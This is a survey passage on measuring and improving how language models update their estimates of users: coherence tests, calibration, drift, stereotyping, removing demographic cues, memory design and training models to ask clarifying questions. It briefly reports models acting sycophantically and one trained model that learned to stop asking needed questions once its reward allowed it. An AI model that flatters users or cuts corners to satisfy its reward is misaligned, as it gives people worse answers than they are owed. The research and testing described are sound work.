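A note listing the memories and assumptions behind an answer can't cover an influence that neither the model nor the company has detected. If a user gets shorter answers because of her dialect, there may be no stored memory or assumption to list. Someone would have to find the difference by comparing the answers that many users get to the same question.

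## How can one test whether a model updates well?

To find out whether a model moved its estimate of a user by the right amount, a tester can compare the estimate with the truth about that user. Accuracy and the calibration slope are both measured this way. But the truth about users is hard to collect, so many researchers instead check whether a model's answers agree with one another, which requires no information about the users. These checks can prove that something is wrong, but a model can pass all of them and still misjudge most of its users.

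### Testing against the truth

The usual method is to hide something a real person said or chose and have the model predict it from the rest, as Peng and colleagues did with their digital twins. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of updating, because it also depends on how much the description reveals and how steady people's answers are. The calibration slope is more informative because answers that depend partly on mood scatter around the predictions, which lowers accuracy but doesn't tilt the fitted line. A slope of 0.5 still means that the model shifted its predictions twice as far as it should have. The tester needs enough users in each group to fit a separate line for each, since opposite errors can cancel out across the population.

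One way to test updating without real users is to invent a problem whose correct answer can be calculated. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented eight classes of protein and gave models every probability they needed to work out a protein's class from up to six experiments. Without step-by-step reasoning, even recent models gave probabilities that were far from correct. With step-by-step reasoning, Google's Gemma 4 31B came very close to the correct probabilities and identified the proteins as well as an ideal reasoner. Arithmetic is therefore probably not the main obstacle for a good reasoning model. But with a real user, the model has to estimate the probabilities itself, for example how much a remark about sailing reveals about her willingness to take risks.

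A model that is well calibrated on one form of a question can still contradict itself on another. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked models whether a label fitted a text and, separately, whether it did not fit. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. Jev, which the company TypeSafe trained to give calibrated probabilities instead of text, missed by 6.4 percentage points on average. The open model Qwen3.8-27B missed by 12.2 points when it wrote its probabilities out, and by 29.3 points when the researchers used the probability it gave to "yes" as its next word. How coherent a model appears can therefore depend heavily on how one obtains its probabilities.

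### Comparing a model with itself

Rules of coherence may not apply to language models. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that these rules apply only to things with beliefs. On their view, a model that has only learned to predict text may have no beliefs, but further training for truthfulness can give it some. Coherence matters to a user for a simpler reason, because if a model estimates the same thing about her in two ways and gets different results, at least one result is wrong.

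Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven current models' estimates follow the law of total probability, by which the estimate for a stranger must equal the weighted average of the estimates for each group. In one problem, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the prompt includes each source's track record. Potash asked for the probability that the plant will close (30.7%) and the probability that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful (25.8%). Potash also asked how likely the plant was to close if a completely reliable check had shown the newspaper to be careful (11.4%) or careless (37.4%). The correct answers, given in parentheses, satisfy the law because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

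Each question went to the model in a separate chat, so that it couldn't adjust one answer to match another. Separate chats make the test much harder. In another experiment, Filbry and colleagues asked models about future events and counted how often their answers broke basic rules of probability. When each question had its own chat, almost every model broke almost every rule in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions were in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. Separate chats are the better test of an assistant, because it normally advises each user without seeing what it would have told someone else.

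Potash measures the disagreement in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a probability of 60% gives odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

residual = log-odds of the direct answer − log-odds of the weighted average

A residual of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, and much less near 0% or 100%. Going from 1% to 2% adds about as much to the log-odds as going from 33% to 50%, because each change roughly doubles the odds.

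Some residuals are noise, since a model may change its answer when the wording changes. Potash therefore asks some of the questions in three wordings and measures this *rewording noise* by how much the residual varies between them. Averaging the three residuals leaves a third of the noise variance, which Potash subtracts. The remainder is *persistent incoherence*, the disagreement that shows up however one phrases the question.

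| Model | Average size of residual | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than two percentage points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had equal residuals, but GLM's came mostly from unstable answers, so asking several times and averaging would reduce its residual much more than Gemini's. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exact on most problems but far off on a few, so its persistent figure, which gives extra weight to large errors, is higher than its average. The estimates of persistent incoherence come from only 83 comparisons per model, so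 small differences between them mean little.

In every model, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer, and the rank correlation between their sizes ranged from 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The correlation still makes the residual useful when nobody knows the truth, as with most facts about users. But the residual doesn't show which answer to trust. When the direct answer and the weighted average clearly disagreed, the weighted average was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

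Potash's problems ask about hidden variables such as which of three faults a pump has or whether a source is careful, but never about a user. The method and the link between large residuals and errors both apply directly to users, with the user's group in place of the fault, but the scores may not carry over. All seven models did almost perfectly on simple problems that stated every number. Most did worse when the problem used words such as "usually" or required several linked inferences, and descriptions of users rarely contain numbers. Developers may also have trained their models not to judge people by group, which could distort answers about users in ways that questions about pumps wouldn't reveal.

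*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) came closer by applying the same law to patients. The researchers asked models for the probability of a condition such as heart disease, first without one of the patient's attributes and then with each value that attribute could take. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all from 2025, usually violated the law by much more than a simple statistical model trained on the data. These models are older than those Potash tested, so it is unclear whether Potash's better results reflect better models or easier problems.

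### Predictable changes of mind

An ideal reasoner can't predict which way its own estimate will move. The *Martingale Score* of He and colleagues tests this with a regression across many questions:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

The score is the slope M. If M is 0.1, a model that starts at 80% will on average move five points further upwards than one that starts at 30%. A positive score means the model tends to become more convinced of whatever it already favoured.

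In a study by He and colleagues, a second model rated how strongly a model's text supported a claim at different points in its reasoning. When models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for decisions on whether to accept academic papers and 0.10 for questions of value from a debating forum. On forecasts, higher scores were associated with less accurate predictions. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question instead, no combination showed a clear effect. The models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, date from 2024 and 2025.

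These changes happened while the models reasoned, with no new outside evidence. An assistant that knows little about a user could make the same mistake. Suppose it knows only that the investor is 68 and starts out 70% sure that she wants caution. If it usually becomes surer after a few paragraphs of reasoning, it is treating its own elaborations as evidence.

The slope, M, can miss a drift that affects all users equally. If an assistant lowers every user's estimated risk tolerance by the same amount during a chat, M is zero and only the constant reveals the problem. Real conversations pose a further difficulty, because the martingale property assumes that evidence turns up about as often as the reasoner expects. If an assistant believes that 10% of 68-year-olds want mostly shares, when the true figure is 20%, its estimates should rise on average as it talks to them. This predictable rise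 would come from a wrong starting estimate rather than faulty updating.

### Does a model act on the probabilities it states?

All these tests use probabilities that the model states when asked, so they would be of little use if its advice depended on something else. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for a connection between a model's stated probabilities and its decisions in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per area, they asked a model 16 separate questions, three about how likely something was and thirteen about what to decide, such as whether to test the patient. They then checked whether one hidden number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all the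 answers.

For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder could usually predict decisions well from answers about likelihood, and likelihood answers from decisions. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Less capable models were harder to predict and more sensitive to presentation. A model should make the same choice whether a decision rule sets a threshold of 33%, treats a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or offers a bet at two to one. But weaker models often needed to be more confident before they would bet. Of the three models the researchers examined most closely on this point, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to treating these rules alike.

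A single answer is still a noisy measure. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about the same case several times, and about half the variation in the stated probability came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. A tester should therefore ask repeatedly and average the answers. Yamin and colleagues also found that a model's decisions could contain information missing from its stated probabilities. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting a patient's true condition by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. The models that did well on this test weren't reliably the ones that obeyed the law of total probability.

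The connection between stated beliefs and decisions may be weaker for judgments about social groups, which Smolin and Wilder didn't test. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2024 and 2025, on a scenario about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Both models first answered that the man was probably the doctor, and updated in the right direction when told which of them had performed surgery. In a later scenario, a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and someone said the man was more likely to be a doctor. Both models rated this statement as unfair and unintelligent.

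Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the models' estimates partly justify their responses. In nearly every trial, the models had estimated that no nurses perform surgery. If that were true, anyone who had performed surgery would be a doctor, and the statement would be false. But the models also condemned similar statements about butchers, firefighters and construction workers, so they may just be reacting to judgments based on gender. A model with that tendency might state equal probabilities for two groups and still give them different advice. Researchers should therefore ask for an estimate in one chat and a recommendation in another, and compare how far each shifts as the model learns about the user.

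### A test for descriptions of users

The following test is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published experiment. A tester asks a model, in separate chats, how likely a user is to want mostly shares. The model says 50% when it knows nothing about the user, 80% when the user belongs to group A and 40% when the user belongs to group B. The groups are equal in size, and the model, when asked, says so too. The weighted average is then

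0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

The log-odds are 0 at 50% and 0.41 at 60%, so the residual is about −0.41, slightly larger than the average for Claude Haiku 5.5 on Potash's problems.

The residual shows that the three estimates are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. The model could fix this by raising its estimate for a stranger to 60%, lowering its estimate for A to 60%, or lowering its estimate for B to 20%. The tester also has to ask the model how large the groups are, because the same three estimates would be coherent if it estimated that only a quarter of users were in A.

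A user who volunteers her group may reveal more than the group itself, so the prompt should attribute that information to a reliable record about a randomly chosen user, much as Potash's prompts did. Repeating each prompt in several wordings separates noise from persistent incoherence. If the tester adds a statement by the user, the model also has to estimate her group again.

Four more checks cover what the law of total probability leaves out. One is that the gap between the groups should narrow as the model learns more about the individual, as it did in the earlier example that rated risk tolerance from 0 to 10. The tester should use a scale like this, because the gap between two probabilities can stay the same or widen for a while even when the model updates perfectly. For example, the right estimates for the 68-year-old and the 30-year-old were 30 points apart both before and after they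 said that ups and downs didn't bother them.

One test is to give the model the same facts in different orders, which should not change its final estimate. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) found that language models could reach different conclusions when the order of the same observations changed, whereas a standard statistical method always reached the same one. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures the effect of order as the model's belief when a piece of evidence comes first minus its average belief when the same piece comes later. The tester should choose facts about the user that don't correct each other, because if a user says that she loves risk and later that she has changed her mind, the order is part of the evidence.

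Even the order of the questions can matter. When Vitali and Banaji asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet how many doctors and nurses perform surgery before asking who the doctor was, it reported 100% certainty every time. When they asked that question afterwards, it typically reported 95%.

Irrelevant details about a user should not change a model's answers. Few facts about a person are entirely irrelevant, but a tester can use one that nearly is, such as the number of the person's last hotel room. Testing with irrelevant details also guards against a false pass on the narrowing-gap test. The gap will also narrow if the model loses track of the user's group as the text gets longer, which may have happened in Zhong and colleagues' conversations about Excel courses. To check for this, the tester can add the same amount of text to two descriptions, relevant in one and irrelevant in the other. The gap should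 narrow only in the first. A user's hopes are also irrelevant to some questions, such as how shares will perform. *BASIL* (2025) tests for sycophancy by comparing the probability a model states after new input with the one Bayes' rule implies, given the probability it stated before.

The last check is that no group does worse with its label than without it. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, proposed this for medical prediction models, and also required that no group do better under another group's label. They trained a model to screen people for sleep apnea, once with age and sex and once without. Using age and sex lowered the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. In four of six sets of clinical data, a standard way of adding such labels significantly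 increased errors for at least one group.

An ideal reasoner with correct statistics would pass this check, because taking a group into account gives the best available estimate, on average, for its members. Suriyakumar and colleagues show one way real models can fail. A model that adds one adjustment for being old and another for being a woman will be wrong about older women if the combined effect of the two traits differs from the sum of those adjustments. An assistant that combined a stereotype about age with one about gender would make the same mistake about the investor. A simple remedy can be to use the general prediction for any group that does worse with its label.

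A tester can run this check on an assistant without training a second model. The tester asks the assistant the same question with and without the label, then has real users from the group, or experts who know their circumstances, judge the answers without knowing which is which. But small groups need many judgments before a difference can be distinguished from chance.

### Why a coherent model can still be wrong

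A model can ignore the user and still pass several tests of updating. If it says 50% to everyone, it satisfies the law of total probability, because the average of 50% and 50% is 50%. Its Martingale Score is zero because its answer never changes. It shows no gap between groups, and neither the order of the facts nor irrelevant details affect it. No group does worse when the model is given its label, since the label doesn't affect the answer. Yamin and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that acts at random and reports random probabilities, which passes one of their two main tests.

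Coherence doesn't rule out stereotyping either. Suppose 60% of users in group A and 40% in group B want mostly shares. The table compares four models that all estimate 50% for a stranger. A model's avoidable error is the squared difference between its estimate and the true proportion. A model that isn't given the user's group and estimates 50% has an avoidable error of 0.01 in both groups.

| Estimate for A and B | Log-odds residual | Calibration slope | Avoidable error, A | Avoidable error, B |
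| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% and 40% | −0.41 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | undefined | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 90% and 10% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% and 40% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model that gives 90% and 10% has a perfect residual, but it exaggerates the difference between the groups fourfold, and its answers are less accurate for both groups than they would be without the group label. The incoherent model in the top row is more accurate, though it fails the group check for A because it moved in the right direction but three times as far as it should have. By this measure, a label makes a model's answers less accurate once the model moves more than twice as far as it should.

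The calibration slope identifies both of these faults, but it is undefined for the model that ignores the user, because that model's predictions don't vary. The only way to see what that model is missing is to compare its errors with those of a better model. A developer could run the coherence checks on a very large number of invented descriptions to decide which kinds of question to put to real users first. Some of those questions should still be chosen at random, because a model that ignores its users will pass every coherence check.

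## How can models be trained or built to update better?

As a model learns about a user, it may change its answers too little, change them too much, or react to an irrelevant cue. Fixing one of these faults may not fix the others. Developers can retrain the model, alter its internal calculations while it runs, or change its memory and the way it asks questions.

### Imitating a reasoner that makes mistakes

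Qiu and colleagues built their exact Bayesian flight-booking assistant partly as a teacher for other models. They first tested eight ordinary models on the same task, learning a simulated traveller's preferences over five rounds. Two of these were Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 70B, both from 2024. Gemma picked the right flight 37% of the time after one round, barely better than guessing, and was still at 37% after five. Llama did best of the eight, rising from 45% to 58%, but the Bayesian assistant reached 81%.

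According to *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. Gemma did no better after thirty rounds of evidence. Even when the researchers gave it the exact assistant's estimate of the traveller's preferences, its accuracy rose only to 38%. Gemma therefore had trouble both learning the traveller's preferences and using them.

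The researchers generated ten five-round conversations for each of the 624 possible sets of preferences, with the exact assistant making the recommendations. They then trained Gemma to predict the assistant's recommendation at each point. The assistant knew nothing about a traveller at the start, so many of the recommendations Gemma learned to imitate were wrong. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of Gemma on conversations with an assistant that already knew the traveller's preferences and was always right.

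| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Flights, 1 round | Flights, 5 rounds | Hotels, 5 rounds | Web shopping, 5 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 37% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Trained on right answers | 50% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Trained on Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Upper bound | 58% | 81% | 81% | 84% |

The training covered only flights, so the gains on hotels and shopping show that Gemma learned something more general. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task. The shopping task is harder because it uses real products with long descriptions. Its range of possible preferences is also too large to build an exact assistant, so the upper bound for shopping comes from a copy of Gemma trained on that task.

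The exact assistant's guesses, even when wrong, can teach a model better than right answers because they are more consistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of all the travellers who would make the same first choice, 50% would next take flight 1, 30% flight 2 and 20% flight 3. Training on right answers shows Gemma all three recommendations after the same conversation, with nothing in the text to explain the difference. The exact assistant would recommend flight 1 every time, so its examples show what the evidence supports. Right answers also favour flight 1 on average, but Gemma has to learn this from much noisier examples.

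The errors themselves don't explain the benefit. Gemma reached only 45% when the researchers replaced 40% of the right answers with random wrong ones, which is about as many errors as the exact assistant makes. Noise may not be the whole explanation either, since training on more examples made no significant difference.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked for a further explanation inside the trained copies of Gemma. They used probes to read each copy's estimate of the traveller's preferences, then calculated which flight that estimate implied. For the copy trained on Bayesian guesses, the calculated choice agreed with the exact assistant's 86% of the time, barely more often than the copy's own recommendations did (84%). For the copy trained on right answers, the figures were 78% and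 69%, so that copy had learned things about the traveller that it didn't use in its recommendations.

The researchers also replaced part of the internal estimate with a different one. The Bayesian-trained copy usually changed its recommendation when the new estimate implied a different one, and otherwise kept it. It scored 77% on a measure that weights both cases equally, while the other copy scored 52%. Shuffling the evidence had no significant effect on either copy's accuracy, so both passed the test of order described earlier.

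Bayesian teaching also improved results for simulated travellers with unusual tastes. The original Gemma did worse the further a traveller's preferences were from what the model predicted for people in general, but the Bayesian-trained copy did not.

Qiu and colleagues then tested the models on the choices of 500 real people, who rated their own preferences and then picked flights in five rounds. The original models did well from the start, since most people like cheap flights, but they didn't improve as they saw more choices. The trained models did improve, and Bayesian teaching beat training on right answers throughout. It also beat the original model in at least some of the three model families. Every method, including the exact assistant, did much worse with real people than with simulated ones, because people's choices often contradicted their stated preferences.

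The method helps models that update too little, at least on problems like this one. Its main limit is that someone must list every preference a user could have and calculate how each would affect the user's choices. That is easy for four features of a flight, but nobody could do it for everything that matters to the investor. The teacher also treated all 624 sets of preferences as equally likely, so it gave a preference for cheap flights the same probability as a preference for expensive ones. A student model can learn its teacher's poor assumptions. When the teacher started from the opposite of Gemma's own expectations about travellers, Gemma reached 66% instead of 76%.

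The simulated travellers had no names, ages or dialects, so the training can't have taught Gemma how much weight to give such cues. A developer could add groups to the simulation and have the teacher combine group averages with individual choices using the shrinkage formula. The group averages would have to be accurate, though, or the model would learn stereotypes from its teacher.

Imitation should in principle also help a model that moves too far, because the teacher shows it how far to move. Qiu and colleagues did not test this, since they trained only models of seven to nine billion parameters, all of which started out moving too little. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven open models on several kinds of updating and found that larger ones could overreact to coin tosses, predicting close to 0% or 100% when the evidence supported something more moderate.

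Another problem is that nobody knows the exact likelihood of a remark in a real conversation. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) instead uses Llama 3.1 8B to score how well the dialogue fits each of six orders of priority that the other negotiator might have. A separate program then uses the scores to update the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The researchers train a student model to write out the resulting probabilities along with its reply, so that people can inspect them. But the scores are only a model's estimates. If the model scores a fondness for beer as fitting men much better than women, the program will carry that stereotype into its probabilities.

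### Training a model not to drift

A model's answers can also shift when it has learned nothing new. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with each answer depending on the ones before it. The earlier answers come from the model itself and add no outside evidence, so the probability of each option should stay the same on average, which is called the martingale property. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

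One remedy that needs no training is to first ask the model the question several times in separate chats, then put those answers into the prompt as "seeds". This gives the model a rough estimate of its own uncertainty, and its probabilities settle sooner.

The other remedy trains the model to begin where it would otherwise end up. Write pₖ for the model's probabilities for its *k*-th answer from now, averaged over several simulated runs. Training then minimizes

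loss = average of H(pₖ₂, pₖ₁) over pairs with k₁ < k₂

H(p, q) = −Σ p(a) × log q(a)

The sum runs over the possible answers *a*. H is the *cross-entropy*, which for a given *p* is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Training holds the later probabilities fixed and adjusts only the earlier ones. For example, if a model gives option A 70% at first but 55% on average a few answers later, the loss is 0.74. It falls to its minimum of 0.69 if the model gives A 55% from the start.

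Training greatly reduced the drift in both Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. It also brought Llama's confidence closer to its accuracy when the prompt contained five seed answers. On three sets of questions, the average gap was 15.7, 8.5 and 6.7 percentage points, compared with 24.6, 12.5 and 10.7 when the original model answered once. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. But with only one seed answer, the gap was larger than the original model's on two of the three sets.

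The method addresses one kind of excessive movement, in which a model treats its own words as evidence. But it trains the model toward its later belief, which may be less accurate than its earlier one. If the model in the earlier example, which was 70% sure the investor wanted caution, usually became 80% sure after writing more, this training would make it start at 80%, even if 70% was closer to the truth. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method stabilizes beliefs whether or not they are correct. They tested it on general knowledge and reasoning questions, not on estimates about users, so it is unknown whether it would improve or worsen an assistant's first guesses about people.

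### Removing the influence of a cue

When a model reacts to the wrong cue, a developer can try to find the reaction inside the model and cancel it. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* does this with matched dialogues. For each of nine groups defined by race, gender or age, GPT-4o wrote 50 pairs of conversations on the same topics. In one conversation of each pair, the user's messages contain cues to the group, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games, which the other replaces with neutral details. Both end with the same request for five film recommendations.

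The researchers subtracted the model's internal numbers for the neutral conversation from those for the conversation with cues. The size of this difference, which represents the cues' effect inside the model, often predicted how much the film recommendations changed. The correlation reached 0.87 for Llama 3 8B with cues that the user was Asian. Cues that the user was Black or that the user was a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues that the user was White changed none of them significantly. That fits the earlier finding that models' default recommendations resemble those they give White users.

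Averaging the differences over many conversations gives a direction for each kind of cue. Write *v* for this direction, scaled to length 1, and *h* for the model's internal numbers at one point in its calculation. The intervention replaces *h* with

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

The product v · h measures how strongly the cue is present in *h*. Setting α to 1 removes the cue's component exactly, and a larger α pushes the model in the opposite direction.

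On Mistral 7B, removing the gender direction lowered the share of films associated with the user's gender by 17 percentage points (nearly one film in a list of five) and hardly affected the share associated with race. But the intervention was often less precise. On Qwen3 8B, removing the race direction in conversations that also contained age cues lowered the share of race-associated films by 13 points and the share of age-associated films by 10. The targeted kind of film became significantly less common in seven of 18 tests on three small models, and the other kind stayed the same in only three of those seven.

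Asking a model to ignore demographics generally worked less well, and sometimes moved Mistral's recommendations further towards the stereotype. Cancelling a random direction in Qwen3 8B had almost no effect, so the choice of direction mattered. However, many of the strongest results came from setting α to 5, which reverses the cue's component and makes it four times as large. These results therefore show the effect of strong overcorrection rather than what happens when the cue is absent.

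The intervention did little damage to general ability, lowering accuracy on a standard test of knowledge by at most 2.8 points at the highest strength and 0.6 points when α was 1. The larger loss is in useful personalization, since a model that can't respond to signs that it is talking to a child may recommend unsuitable films. The method also doesn't distinguish a group from the topics associated with it, and someone who talks about Kwanzaa may well want a film about it, whatever their race. The researchers regard their method as a diagnostic tool rather than something ready for use.

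An ideal reasoner would usually give a weak cue a small weight, but this method aims to give it none. It suits cases where any reaction to the cue would be wrong, such as recommending a salary when the cue is the user's dialect. For the investor, suppressing the direction for older adults might stop a condescending tone, but it might also make the model neglect how soon she will need her money. The experiment included no real conversations, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on them.

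### Storing what happened

Some errors come from what a system stores about its users. Psychologists distinguish *episodic memory*, which holds particular events, from *semantic memory*, which holds general facts. *PRIME* (2025) applies this distinction to assistants, where an episodic memory is what happened in one conversation and a semantic memory is a conclusion about what the user likes or believes. Zhong and colleagues recommend that assistants store a history of individual interactions rather than demographic labels. Their experiments only weakly support this, but there is a good argument for it from probability theory.

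Suppose the investor mentions in March that she sold some shares after the market fell and regretted it when prices recovered. An assistant could store the event or the label "cautious older investor". The label leaves out her regret, which suggests she might act differently next time. It also hides that the conclusion rests on one event and perhaps partly on her age. An assistant that later combines this label with her age will count her age twice, as in the earlier example where stored guesses pulled the estimate back towards the group.

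*QUMem* (2026) describes a memory system that links conclusions to their evidence. It divides each episode into facts, preferences and broader insights. From one conversation, it might record that a user joined a swimming club, that she prefers classes with a supportive atmosphere, and that she tends to choose exercise without much pressure. The last of these is a guess, but every note links to the episode it came from, so the assistant can check the evidence. By contrast, the system in *PersonaVLM* (2026) gives the model a "core memory" at every turn, which can include the user's age and gender even when they are irrelevant to the question.

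The rule for deleting notes matters too. In a pilot experiment in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), the researchers told models to keep old entries, including demographic ones, unless a new message directly contradicted them. They chose this rule to imitate real products, which tend to keep information. Under such a rule, a model would keep the investor's "cautious" label after learning about her secure pension, because the pension doesn't contradict the label, even though it removes most of the reason for assuming it.

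Episodes take up more space than labels, and an assistant that searches them can still retrieve irrelevant ones. A model can instead learn to write a good summary. In *PERSONAMEM-V2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Qwen3 4B to do this with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model read a long history in pieces, rewrote a short memory after each piece, and then answered a question using only that memory. The reward for the final answer also counted towards the earlier rewriting, so the model learned to keep what might matter later, before it knew the question.

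The trained model chose the answer that suited the user from four options 55.2% of the time, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5 Chat, which read the full history. Most of the users' preferences appeared only indirectly, for instance in an email that a user wanted to polish, so this gain addresses the problem of answers shifting too little. But the users were all simulated, and an average score isn't enough because it could improve entirely through users who fit a stereotype. In the same paper's tests, OpenAI's models were right 48.9% of the time about preferences that fitted a stereotype of the user and 33.0% of the time about preferences that went against one. They were right only 17.5% of the time when a preference in the history belonged to someone else, like the golfing son in Google's example.

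### Letting users correct the record

The memory in this experiment is plain text of about 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a user could read it and correct mistakes. A correction is strong evidence about the individual, and it can fix guesses that relied on the wrong cue as well as guesses that went too far. Corrections work best if the system also removes other conclusions drawn from the same mistake. If Gemini had recorded that a parent loves golf because of photos of their son, deleting that note would help little if the memory still listed golfing holidays among the parent's interests. Linking each note to its source would let the system find both.

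People do seem willing to look at such guesses. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that draws conclusions from a person's ChatGPT history and shows the messages behind each one. In their example, a user asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, and the tool infers with 78% confidence that she feels pressure from work. They showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences about themselves. The participants were more often curious than upset, though most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable.

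Some users objected to an inference because it was wrong or gave a distorted picture of them, and they wanted to correct or remove it. Others accepted that an inference was accurate but wanted to limit who could use it, especially advertisers. An edit button would satisfy only the first complaint. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), users also asked for direct control over what an assistant stores, and some didn't know that tools for managing its memory existed. They had particular trouble managing information that the model had inferred.

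Both studies measured real users' attitudes, not whether corrections led to better answers. Users also need to know that the record exists before they can correct it, and most of the ChatGPT users in the earlier field study didn't.

### Learning when to ask

An assistant can ask a good question instead of waiting for evidence. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes that models still rarely ask for clarification and describes several ways to train them to do so. In one, researchers generate possible questions, simulate the user's replies and check which questions lead to correct final answers. They then train the model to prefer those questions and to ask only when necessary. This resembles the earlier calculation of the value of asking the investor a question, but it uses simulated conversations instead of known probabilities.

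Knowing when to ask and knowing what to ask are partly separate skills. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a method that rewards them separately, with a bonus for correctly deciding whether to ask and a reward for how much useful information the question brings in. Without the bonus, the model asked far less often about ambiguous requests, and its questions failed about twice as often, typically because it answered its own question or just restated the request. Without the information reward, the model still asked at roughly the right times, but its answers after asking were worse.

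Models that have learned to ask good questions may still stop too soon. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) removed details from requests and trained models to recover them by questioning a simulated user. When the number of questions was fixed, training raised the score by about 50 points. When the models chose when to stop, they asked too few questions and missed details they could have recovered. Practice with impatient simulated users gave them no clear advantage when they later faced such users.

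*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in a task where the model has to work out which object a user means. In one training run, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. Its reward was still 0.881, not far below another training method's average of 0.918, so the reward did little to encourage more questions.

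Asking questions helps when a model shifts its answers too little, because it brings in new evidence, and when it shifts them too much, because the user's own answer replaces a guess. But these training results come from benchmark tasks and simulated users, and researchers choose how patient those users are, which can determine what the model learns. In the earlier example, asking the investor whether she wanted mostly shares was worth 0.2, so a model trained with a penalty of 0.1 per question would learn to ask her, while one trained with a penalty of 0.3 would learn to assume that she wants caution.

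A model whose reward depends only on the current conversation can also fall into the learning trap described earlier, because it will learn not to ask questions of users from groups in which few people want anything unusual. A developer could reduce this problem by having the assistant ask a random sample of those users anyway and counting what the system learns from their answers as part of the question's value.
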